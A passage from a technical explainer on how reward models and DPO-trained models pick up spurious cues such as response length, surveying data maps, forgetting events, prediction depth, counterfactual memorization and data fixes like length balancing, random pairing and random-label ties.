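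Using margins instead of probabilities also changes which pairs vary most. Among the three invented pairs, the easy pair's margin has a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with 0.81 for both the ambiguous and hard pairs. This is because the easy pair's margin keeps growing after its probability has leveled off near 1. In the Stack and RLCD maps, pairs with high variance tended to have positive mean margins. Singhal and colleagues took this pattern, which the more symmetrical WebGPT map lacked, as a sign that the models were learning useful features from those pairs. But a margin that grows steadily for any reason, including length, would produce the same pattern.

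### Training on the pairs the model finds difficult

If a reward model learns the shortcut from a few easy pairs, removing them might help. Singhal and colleagues tried this with confidence-based truncation. They trained a reward model, measured its mean margin on each pair, and trained a second model on the low-confidence pairs, which made up roughly half of the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, low-confidence pairs | Correlation of score with length, all pairs | Correlation, low-confidence pairs |
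|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 58.8% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Stack | 70% | 59.5% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80% | 77.2% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and training on half as many pairs may explain part of the loss. The correlation with length fell substantially only on Stack, where accuracy fell most, whereas length balancing removed nearly all of the correlation on both WebGPT and Stack. After RLHF, simulated annotators preferred answers from the policy trained with the truncated reward model over the ordinary policy's answers only 44% of the time on WebGPT and Stack, and 50% on RLCD.

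Further maps suggest why the remedy failed. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy pairs from RLCD, the new map shrank toward zero margin and low variance and resembled the map of WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias. The model had apparently learned something besides length from the easy pairs. When the researchers removed the middle of the map instead, the remaining pairs kept the same shape on the map, so a fairly small number of pairs was enough to produce it.

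Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tried the opposite and kept the easy pairs. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations and recorded the mean and variance of each pair's loss across epochs. They trained separate reward models on the half of the pairs with the lowest mean loss, the half with the highest mean loss, and the half with the most variable loss. They used each of these reward models to train a policy, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with reference answers.

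| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| All | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Highest loss | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Most variable loss | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

This reverses the 2020 result, in which the hard and ambiguous examples were the most useful. Noisier labels are a likely reason. Zhang, Jing and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in open preference datasets are wrong, whereas the error classifier of Swayamdipta and colleagues flagged about 3% of one large text dataset and less than 0.1% of WinoGrande. The groups also differ from the earlier regions. For the invented pairs, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.13 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.65 for C. Selecting by variable loss therefore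 picks out pairs like C, which would be in the hard region of the original map. A GPT-4 judge may itself favor long answers, and the win rates can't show whether the low-loss half made the reward model rely more on length.

### Learning order in DPO

A map with one point per epoch is too coarse to show the order in which a model learns pairs during the first epoch. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this order in DPO, where a pair's margin is a constant times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The paper defines a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which the margin stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60% that the chosen response is preferred.

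The study followed 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, using four language models and ten training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Because they never trained on these pairs, the order can't come from memorization or from when a pair appeared in training. It must reflect something about the pairs, or biases that the models and datasets share. Length or style could produce a stable order just as well as real difficulty.

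Computing learned steps requires testing the model after every update, so Gao and colleagues looked for a measure that needs less compute. They trained models on half of the data, computed the DPO loss on the other half, and averaged each pair's loss over three such models. This validation loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step.

Models trained on pairs sorted from low to high validation loss improved at first, then got worse when training reached the difficult, high-loss pairs. On UltraFeedback, the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models. Most of the benefit came from leaving these pairs out, since shuffling the remaining pairs made little difference. Mistral-7B trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback had a win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO.

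Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn and are not necessarily errors. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% did not prevent the decline. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but many still could have been. For example, if 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong. Experiments with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, trained on a smaller and cleaner dataset, support the argument better. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Model size does not change whether a label is correct, so at least some of the difficult pairs must contain a preference that only the larger models could learn.

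Discarding difficult pairs can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on only the easiest half of the pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format and partly to the loss of mathematical pairs, which were often difficult. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. They also report that their method tends to favor longer responses. The lower score and the longer responses would both be expected if easy pairs contain more shortcuts and difficult pairs contain more of the core feature, although response length alone barely distinguished the two groups.

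These experiments trained policies with DPO, and Gao and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply to RLHF. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a similar pattern in DPO with a different measure of difficulty. It uses the gap between the quality scores a language model gave the two responses. Pairs with small gaps led to slower training and worse results, but the paper argues that they still carry useful information if training handles them differently.

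### A similar plot without training dynamics

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed both axes of the data map in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*. They score several candidate responses to each prompt using a language model judge, a reward model, or a measure of similarity to a GPT-4o answer, then plot the mean score on the vertical axis and the variance on the horizontal axis. Both values come from a single round of scoring by a finished model, so the map doesn't show what a model learns first.

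The same corner of the two plots can mean opposite things. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 8 and 7.8. The mean is high and the variance is only 0.01, so the prompt falls in the top-left corner, where easy examples appear on the original map. But the responses are almost equally good, so the pair may well be ambiguous for a reward model during training.

The map had some success as a way of selecting data. Lee and colleagues set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance and divided the rest by mean score. Llama-3-8B trained on the higher-scoring third with SimPO, a variant of DPO, reached a 25.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. With DPO, training on the subset did slightly worse than training on the full dataset, 17.7% against 18.2%.

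Lee and colleagues also look for suspicious labels by checking whether annotators' preferences agree with the scores. But if the scoring model favors long responses, this check will flag correct labels on conflict pairs as errors.

### Why a pair's position does not reveal its cause

A data map shows whether a model agrees with a label but not why. This can badly mislead someone who uses the map to clean data, as the two-feature reward model from earlier shows. The chosen response was better in 90% of pairs and longer in 80%, and the model learned length first. If we treat the pairs with a worse chosen response as mislabeled, we can compare the average confidence for each kind of pair over the five times in the earlier table, from 0.25 to 6.6, with the confidence at the end of training.

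| Chosen response | Share of pairs | Label | Mean confidence, times 0.25 to 6.6 | Confidence in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 72% | Right | .81 | .97 |
| Worse but longer | 8% | Wrong | .61 | .31 |
| Better but shorter | 18% | Right | .39 | .69 |
| Worse and shorter | 2% | Wrong | .19 | .03 |

On the early map, mislabeled pairs with a longer chosen response look easier than correctly labeled pairs with a shorter one. A developer who removed the lowest-confidence fifth of pairs as probable errors would remove every pair in which the shorter response was chosen, even though nine in ten of those pairs were labeled correctly. The longer response would be the chosen one in all the remaining pairs, so a reward model trained on them could reach perfect accuracy from length alone.

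By the end of training, confidence would separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly. The map is therefore useful only to the extent that the model has stopped relying on the shortcut, which is what the developer wanted to find out. How each pair's confidence changes during training also helps distinguish right labels from wrong ones. When the chosen response is better but shorter, confidence falls to about .32 and then recovers, whereas when it is worse and shorter, confidence only falls. A mean over epochs hides this difference, and a run of one or two epochs may end before the recovery.

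Zhang, Jing and colleagues found a related problem in real reward models. A model that filtered each batch by its own loss and trained only on the low-loss pairs scored 71.2% on RewardBench, against 73.7% for a model that filtered nothing. With 40% of the labels flipped, the scores were 67.6% and 71.5%. They attribute the filtering model's lower scores to confirmation bias, in which a model keeps the pairs that agree with its existing errors. Yet high loss was a good indicator of flipped labels. Of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary model, 78% had been flipped. Random flips are an easy test because they have no connection to length or style, whereas natural errors and conflict pairs are harder to tell apart.

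Some high-loss pairs in HH-RLHF illustrate the difficulty. In one, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the chosen response gives advice while the rejected one refuses. If the annotators were judging harmlessness, this label is wrong. In another, a new cat owner asks what to buy. The chosen response is only a question about what the person wants to know, while the rejected one is a long, somewhat confused attempt to help. The label may be an error, or an annotator may have sensibly preferred a short question to a rambling answer. A reward model that favored length would have a high loss on this pair either way.

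The same ambiguity appears in other kinds of classifiers. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) placed the predictions of a weak, bias-prone text classifier on a data map. Examples the classifier got confidently right fell in the easy region, and those it got confidently wrong fell in the hard region, alongside mislabeled examples. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that the entropy of a classifier's predictions over training could not reliably distinguish mislabeled photographs of skin lesions from difficult but correctly labeled ones.

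Separating the causes requires information from outside the map. For a known cue such as length, a developer can mark which response is longer in each pair, as Singhal and colleagues did, and inspect the conflict pairs separately. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead edited the chosen responses to neutralize surface features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping the content. If the edit changes the margin a lot, the model's preference probably depended on surface features. They gave such pairs less weight when training a reward model built on Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on the RM-Bench Hard split was 41.3% with ordinary training, 38.5% when they measured this sensitivity only once, before training, and 50.0% when they kept measuring it as the model learned.

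## Other measurements that show which pairs are learned by shortcut

A data map reduces each pair's history to an average and a spread, so a mislabeled pair can look the same as a correct pair that contradicts a shortcut. Other measurements track how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, how many layers it needs to reach its answer, and how it ranks a pair left out of its training data. Researchers developed the first two on image classifiers, and most of the evidence from reward models concerns the third.

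### Forgetting events

A forgetting event occurs when a model classifies a training example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each example whenever it came up in a batch, just before the update. They called an example unforgettable if the network learned it and never forgot it. When ranking examples, they counted those the network never learned as forgotten infinitely often.

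In all five training runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in MNIST were never forgotten once learned, compared with only 31.3% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Forgetting counts for each example were consistent between runs, with a correlation of 0.89. Retraining without the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 gave about the same test accuracy, so the counts also indicated which examples mattered. But when the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels, the most forgotten examples were the mislabeled ones. A high count can therefore mean that an example is mislabeled, or that it is unusual but correctly labeled.

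In a reward model, a forgetting event would be a change in a pair's margin from positive to negative. If each pair is checked once per epoch, two epochs of training can show at most one event per pair, and one epoch can show none. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of examples by forgetting events took about 25 epochs to become a reasonable guide to the final ranking and 75 to settle. To use this measure on a normal reward model, a developer would have to check a fixed set of pairs at many checkpoints, as Gao and colleagues did for learned steps in DPO.

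The count can also miss pairs that contradict a shortcut. The two-feature reward model from earlier learns pairs with a better but shorter chosen response late, at about time 6.6, and never forgets them, so they count as unforgettable. It forgets only pairs with a worse but longer chosen response, which are mislabeled. If training stops before time 6.6, the model has not learned any pair with a shorter chosen response, so these pairs rank as the most forgotten, although most are correctly labeled. The count therefore finds conflict pairs best while the model still depends on the shortcut.

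An experiment on text classifiers fits this reasoning. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) describes training three classifiers on MNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, to recognize when one sentence implies the other ("entailment"). Word overlap is the shortcut, as in the BERT example earlier. The researchers collected the examples that each classifier forgot at least once or never learned. Over five epochs, the weakest classifier, which ignored word order, had 63,390 such examples, while BERT had 17,748.

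In the full dataset, word overlap averaged 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the rest. Among the weak classifier's forgettable examples, it averaged 0.26 for entailment pairs and 0.30 for the rest, so this set contained many exceptions to the shortcut. Among BERT's forgettable examples, both averages were 0.26.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then took a BERT model trained on all of MNLI and trained it for three more epochs on only the forgettable examples. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, where the overlap cannot predict the label.

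| Extra training | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| BERT's own forgettable examples | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| The weak classifier's forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% |

Further training on the same number of random examples barely helped, so the gain came from the choice of examples. Training only on the forgettable examples, without first training on the full dataset, gave poor results. Preference labels are noisier than the labels in these datasets, so a set of forgettable preference pairs would probably contain more errors, and extra training on it would reinforce them.

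### Prediction depth

Researchers can also study an example through a model's layers, without a long training history. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) defined prediction depth as the earliest layer from which the network's final answer can be read. At each layer, they compared an image's representation with those of the training images and let the 30 nearest ones vote on its class. The prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

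On average, the network had learned low-depth images early in training. Measuring depth requires only one copy of the weights, so a developer can do it at any checkpoint. Depth also varied little across random seeds and similar architectures.

However, depth describes the network's answer, which may be wrong. Baldock and colleagues compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. Some images had a low depth when held out but a high depth in training. When these images were held out, the networks quickly assigned them to another class, almost always wrongly, and even in training the networks had difficulty learning their labels. This group included mislabeled images and birds photographed in flight against a blue sky, which the networks classified as airplanes. A short, correct response might show the same pattern in a reward model that favors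 length, so depth does not resolve the data map's ambiguity either.

Earlier layers can be more accurate than the full network. For 100 held-out images that were hard to classify but easy to connect with their label in training, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time.

### Using depth to flag shortcuts early

If shortcuts are easy features, examples that a network solves by shortcut should have a low depth, and this should be visible early in training. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. They call a spurious feature harmful to a model if breaking the feature's link with the label would make the labels harder for that model to predict. They call it benign if it is harder to learn than the core feature.

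In their first experiment, each image had a spurious image in its top half and a core image in its bottom half. Both predicted the label perfectly during training. The researchers measured the average depth of each kind of image separately, trained a ResNet18 on the combined images, and then blanked out the spurious half to see how well the network did with the core half alone.

| Core image (depth) | Spurious image (depth) | Accuracy on the core image alone |
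|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

Chance is 50%. The network ignored the spurious image whenever it was harder than the core image and relied on it when it was easier, although the last result varied by about 20 points between runs. Unlike preference data, these images included no conflict examples, so the difference in depth may matter less for a cue such as length.

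In one medical experiment, a 121-layer network, DenseNet-121, learned to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. After the first epoch, the distribution of depths already had peaks at layers 4 and 40, which hardly changed afterwards. A third peak, at layer 88, grew as the network learned the harder images. Heat maps showed that the early layers responded to drains and other irrelevant marks.

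The finished network separated sick patients with a drain from healthy patients with an AUC of 0.94, where AUC is the probability that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one. For sick patients without a drain, the AUC was 0.74. Average depth was 53.4 when every sick patient in the data had a drain, and 75.3 when none did. Accuracy during training did not reveal the problem. In all of Murali and colleagues' datasets with spurious features, which included X-rays for COVID-19 and pneumonia, a suspicious peak appeared within two epochs.

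The peak shows only that many examples are easy for the network. It was suspicious here because detecting these diseases is hard even for radiologists, and the researchers still needed heat maps to find out what the early layers used. Many preference pairs are easy for good reasons, such as when one response is gibberish, and they would produce an early peak too. A reward model's training may also last only two epochs, in which case the warning would come after the run had ended. A developer would need to measure depth within the first epoch, which these experiments did not test.

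### Depth in language models

The link between depth and learning order also appears in language models, but it is weaker. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) fitted a small translation for each layer that turns the layer's representation into a next-word prediction, trained to match the model's final output. They defined a question's depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They also used the 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find the training step after which the model's answer to each question stayed the same.

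The rank correlation between the two was positive on all 11 multiple-choice tasks with a reported value, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66 with a median of 0.53. On some of these tasks the model hardly did better than guessing, so a fixed answer doesn't mean it had learned anything. The correlation also depended on the lens. For detecting duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the older logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier layers without a translation. According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a later version of the tuned-lens paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained, so depths measured with them may change as the lenses improve.

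Exceptions to a pattern may not show up in a fine-tuned language model as predictions that form only in late layers. A common view of image classifiers is that early layers hold general patterns and late layers store exceptions. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether this holds for language models. They fine-tuned four small models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed at random, then replaced layers with ones from models trained on the original labels to see which layers the memorized labels depended on.

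Replacing a single layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In the two tasks examined closely, undoing all of it required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, especially in tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Later layers played a larger part in tasks where the model generalized well. If a reward model stores exceptions to a length shortcut in the same way, they could be in early or late layers, depending on the task.

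None of these studies measured depth in a reward model. A tuned lens predicts words, but a reward model outputs a score, so a developer would have to fit a new map from each layer to the final score. The pair's depth would then be the layer from which the margin's sign no longer changes.

### Counterfactual memorization in reward models

Another way to find out what a model has memorized is to train it without a pair and see whether it still ranks that pair correctly. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They define a pair's counterfactual memorization as

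CM = E[σ(m) | pair in the training set] − E[σ(m) | pair held out],

where σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the pair's label and E is the average over models.

Suppose models give a pair's label a probability of .90 after training on it but .35 if they have never seen it. The difference is .55, so the models get the pair right mainly because they have seen its label. A difference of .10 could come from .95 and .85, where the models rank the pair correctly in both cases, or from .40 and .30, where they rank it incorrectly in both. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore examined both probabilities as well as the difference.

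The researchers drew 25 random subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset, because retraining a model for every pair would take far too much compute. Every pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They held out all of a user's pairs together, because a model could otherwise learn that person's tastes from the remaining ones. The models were 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, trained with LoRA.

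One dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people in many countries, who rated responses from 1 to 100. At the start of each conversation, the responses came from a pool of 21 language models. The other dataset, COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs from English-speaking users in India and the United States. A single Llama model wrote all the responses in COMMUNITY, and users only picked the best of four.

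To explain the results, the researchers described each response with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. They then used a small neural network to predict each measure from the differences between the two responses. The table gives R², the share of variance the network explained on pairs not used to train it.

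| Predicted measure | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after training on the pair | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability when held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, gave an estimate of how much each group of features contributed. A larger number means the group had more influence on the prediction, whether by raising or lowering it.

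| Dataset and feature group | After training | Held out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM: compliance, refusal and similar behaviors | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| COMMUNITY: estimated preference gap | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
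| COMMUNITY: user's background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| COMMUNITY: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### Memorizing the easy pairs

The models memorized pairs in which the user clearly preferred one response. In PRISM, the probability after training rose steadily with the gap between the two ratings, while the held-out probability hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorize only the difficult ones. They suggest that the models lower their loss by widening margins where that is safe.

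This is the least secure of their findings. The loss for PRISM included the rating gap, which earlier work had found to help when responses clearly differ and hurt when they are similar, so this term may have produced part of the pattern. The COMMUNITY models trained without it and still showed the pattern, but COMMUNITY has no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the gap from prompts that several users had answered. Only about 2% of conversations started from a supplied prompt. In PRISM, the rating gap alone explained 36% of the variance after training and 30% when held out, a much smaller contrast than in the Shapley values.

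### Memorizing how the dataset was made

The reward models also learned features of how each dataset was collected. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written a response. The reward models never saw the language model's name, so they must have recognized its style. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' ranking. When a user chose a response from a generally unpopular language model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on pairs they had not.

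Like length, authorship is a proxy for quality, because better models write better answers. It becomes a shortcut when a weak model gives the better response or a new model imitates a popular style.

In COMMUNITY, the held-out probability was much lower for users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. It is still unclear what the reward models learned from these users' prompts and choices.

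### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

In PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on pairs the models had trained on. The models tended to rank a pair correctly without having seen it if the chosen response was longer or more complex, but needed to see the label if it was shorter or simpler. Likewise, they generalized readily to pairs in which the user chose a response that complied with the request, but had to memorize those in which the user preferred a refusal.

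The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations into a small number of recurring features, on the differences between paired responses. This analysis did not start from a fixed list of features, but it gave similar results. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs tended to have brief chosen responses, some only one word long. Pairs that the models ranked correctly either way had long, neutral responses that complied fully. The regions were harder to tell apart in COMMUNITY, perhaps because a single model wrote all the responses.

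Sycophancy contributed little overall, except for accepting the user's framing without question. When only the chosen response did this, the models ranked the pair poorly unless they had trained on it.

### Why rising training accuracy can mislead

When the two-feature model recovers on conflict pairs, it has learned to use correctness, but a real reward model has enough parameters to recover by memorizing the pairs. It can then rank nearly every conflict pair in its training data correctly while still ranking new ones by length. Data maps and forgetting counts made from training pairs would not distinguish the two cases, because they would record the conflict pairs as learned in both.

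The gap between training and validation performance widened after the first epoch. Training loss fell sharply at the start of the second and third epochs, when the models began seeing the same pairs again. Validation accuracy peaked after the first epoch, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, and was down to 63% and 69% after the third.

High memorization does not identify a shortcut by itself. A model that judges correctness well will also give the wrong label of a mislabeled pair a low probability when the pair is held out, and a higher one after training on it. Each held-out average comes from only five models, so random variation adds uncertainty. The regression finds associations, so it cannot establish that length caused a particular ranking. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, which makes it less likely that the findings are specific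 to the smallest model. However, reward models in current use are often much larger.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to bring out memorization and compared only the finished models. Their results therefore do not show when the models learned the shortcut, or whether reliance on length was stronger or weaker after the first epoch, where many developers would stop. Repeating the comparison at saved checkpoints would show this but would require scoring the data many times. Recording margins during the first epoch would take less computation. The model has not yet trained on any pair it meets in that epoch, so the margin just before each update is effectively a held-out measurement. Plotting these margins separately for aligned and conflict pairs would show when length starts to decide the ranking and whether its influence later fades.

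## Changing the preference data before training

If longer responses are no longer preferred more often in the data, a reward model has no basis for starting or continuing to favor them. In principle, a developer can therefore prevent this shortcut by changing the data before training, without knowing when it would have formed. Collecting more pairs from the same source would not help, because they would have the same bias.

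The argument is incomplete because a reward model may already have some preferences from pretraining. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found a slight preference for bold text in a model trained without any, which may be an example. Neutral data don't teach the model to favor a cue, but they may not remove a preference it already has. It therefore matters whether a change to the data only stops rewarding a cue or also penalizes it.

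### Balancing length and pairing responses at random

Singhal and colleagues tried both removing pairs and adding them. To balance the data by length, they sorted pairs into narrow bins by the difference in length between the two responses, then discarded pairs until the longer response was chosen as often as it was rejected at each size of difference. Given how often the longer response is chosen in each dataset, balancing must discard at least about 11% of WebGPT, 19% of Stack and 26% of RLCD.

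Random pairing adds pairs in which the chosen response was written for the prompt and the rejected response was drawn at random from those written for other prompts. Length barely predicts the label in these pairs, because the rejected response is about as likely to be longer as shorter.

| Dataset | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: balanced | Accuracy: random pairing | Correlation with length: original | Correlation: balanced | Correlation: random pairing |
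|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by eight or nine points. Some loss was inevitable because the longer response still wins more often in the held-out pairs, and the model could no longer use length to predict the winner. But the balanced WebGPT model was barely more accurate than chance. Either the model trained on the full data had learned little besides length, or the discarded pairs were needed to learn anything else.

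The slightly negative correlations may be noise, but balancing can also overcorrect, as the two-feature reward model from earlier shows. Originally, the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, and length ends up contributing ln 4 = 1.39 to the margin. Balancing discards three of every four pairs in which the chosen response is longer. This lowers length's final contribution by exactly ln 4, to zero. The first training step also leaves length's contribution unchanged, so it never rises.

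In the modified version, annotators judge only quality, but better responses are usually longer. Without balancing, length's final contribution is zero. Balancing subtracts the same ln 4 (about 1.39), so the finished model penalizes length by that amount. Equalizing average lengths is therefore the wrong goal when better responses tend to be longer.

RLCD is puzzling because the correlation hardly moved. The balanced model still ranked 73.1% of pairs correctly, so it had learned a lot besides which response was longer, and what it learned may correlate with length. RLCD responses average only 45 tokens, compared with 169 for WebGPT and 236 for Stack. In replies this short, a helpful answer usually needs more words than a dismissive one. The instructions to write a worse response probably made this difference very consistent. A reward model that learned to recognize substance would then score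 longer answers higher without using length itself.

Another possibility is that length still predicted the label for some kinds of prompt after the whole dataset was balanced. A preference inherited from Llama-7B is a less likely explanation, because reward models built on the same base lost the correlation on the other two datasets. Scoring padded copies of the same answers would help separate these explanations, because padding adds words without substance.

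Random pairing had a better trade-off. It roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and lowered it by about a third on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. But the added pairs mostly teach a reward model to recognize whether a response is on topic, which is much easier than recognizing whether it contains a subtle error.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea. It compares relevant responses with irrelevant ones, and also labels pairs of responses written for other prompts as equally good answers to the current one. This augmentation raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15%. The added pairs are therefore compatible with good accuracy, but RewardBench doesn't hold style fixed, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the length bias went away.

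### Why ties with random labels help

Moya and colleagues add ties to the preference data, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. They pick one response in each pair at random and label it as chosen. These labels contain no information, but they still change the model, because a confident mistake increases the loss much more than a confident correct prediction reduces it.

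Averaged over the two possible labels, a tie with margin m has the loss

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest at m = 0. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the random label agrees with the model and 2.13 when it disagrees. The average is 1.13, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero. Gradient descent therefore pushes the margin toward zero, with a strength of ½tanh(|m|/2). This is 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.38 at a margin of 2, and it never exceeds 0.5. Since the two responses have the same core features, in a linear model only the weights on spurious features can change the margin.

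A tie has no effect at the start of training, when its margin is zero. Unlike balancing, ties therefore do not stop length from gaining weight at the first step. Once the weight has begun to grow, they reduce it toward zero and stop when it gets there, so they should not overcorrect as balancing can.

If a quarter of the training pairs in the original two-feature example are ties with length differences of the usual size, length's final contribution falls from 1.39 to 0.67. The contribution of correctness falls only from 2.20 to 2.03. The ties push length's contribution toward zero, but it stays above zero because the ordinary pairs still favor longer responses.

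Moya and colleagues derived a general bound for small margins. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ the mean squared spurious difference in those pairs, and τ the same quantity in the ties. If the spurious features vary equally in every direction, the spurious weights shrink to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of their former size. In their linear experiments, τ was five times λ. At that ratio, making 10% of the data ties reduces the weights to 64% of their original size, and 25% reduces them to 38%. Ties with a large spurious contrast are thus worth more than ties between nearly identical responses.

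The method also worked for nonlinear models. A small neural network trained on artificial preference pairs ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly when the researchers reversed the spurious correlation, and adding more ordinary data did not help. When ties made up a quarter of the data, it ranked about 70% correctly. In the hotel task described earlier, which used DPO on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant attributes carried no information and from 64% to 87% when their correlation with value was reversed. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at 92%.

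The hotel result has a small anomaly. A model that ignored the irrelevant attributes should do equally well in both shifted tests, but the trained model did better when the correlation was reversed. It may have learned to slightly favor hotels with less impressive lobbies, which the linear theory does not predict.

### Choosing ties and retraining from the start

A developer can save training time by adding only the ties that a biased model gets most wrong, since a tie with a margin of zero does not change the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues train a model on ordinary pairs, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. They then train a new model from the same starting point as the first, using the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

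They also derived a more thorough score, which measures a tie's influence on the mean squared spurious margin. It multiplies the strength of the tie's push, tanh(m/2), by a term for how well the push opposes the model's current reliance on spurious features. Computing that term requires gradients and an estimate of the loss's curvature. But if the spurious differences in the ties follow a Gaussian distribution shaped like the one in the ordinary data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m·tanh(m/2). Ranking ties by the size of the margin is then the best option when only the margins are known.

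The experiments support the rule that takes less work to apply. One used a small reward model trained on artificial features with a loss equivalent to the Bradley–Terry loss. Adding 500 ties with large margins made the model more accurate under a reversed correlation than adding 1,500 random ties did. The others used DPO to train language models on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two responses was always the better one, and the researchers inserted blue diamonds so that the safer response usually had more. The table gives accuracy after they reversed the spurious correlation.

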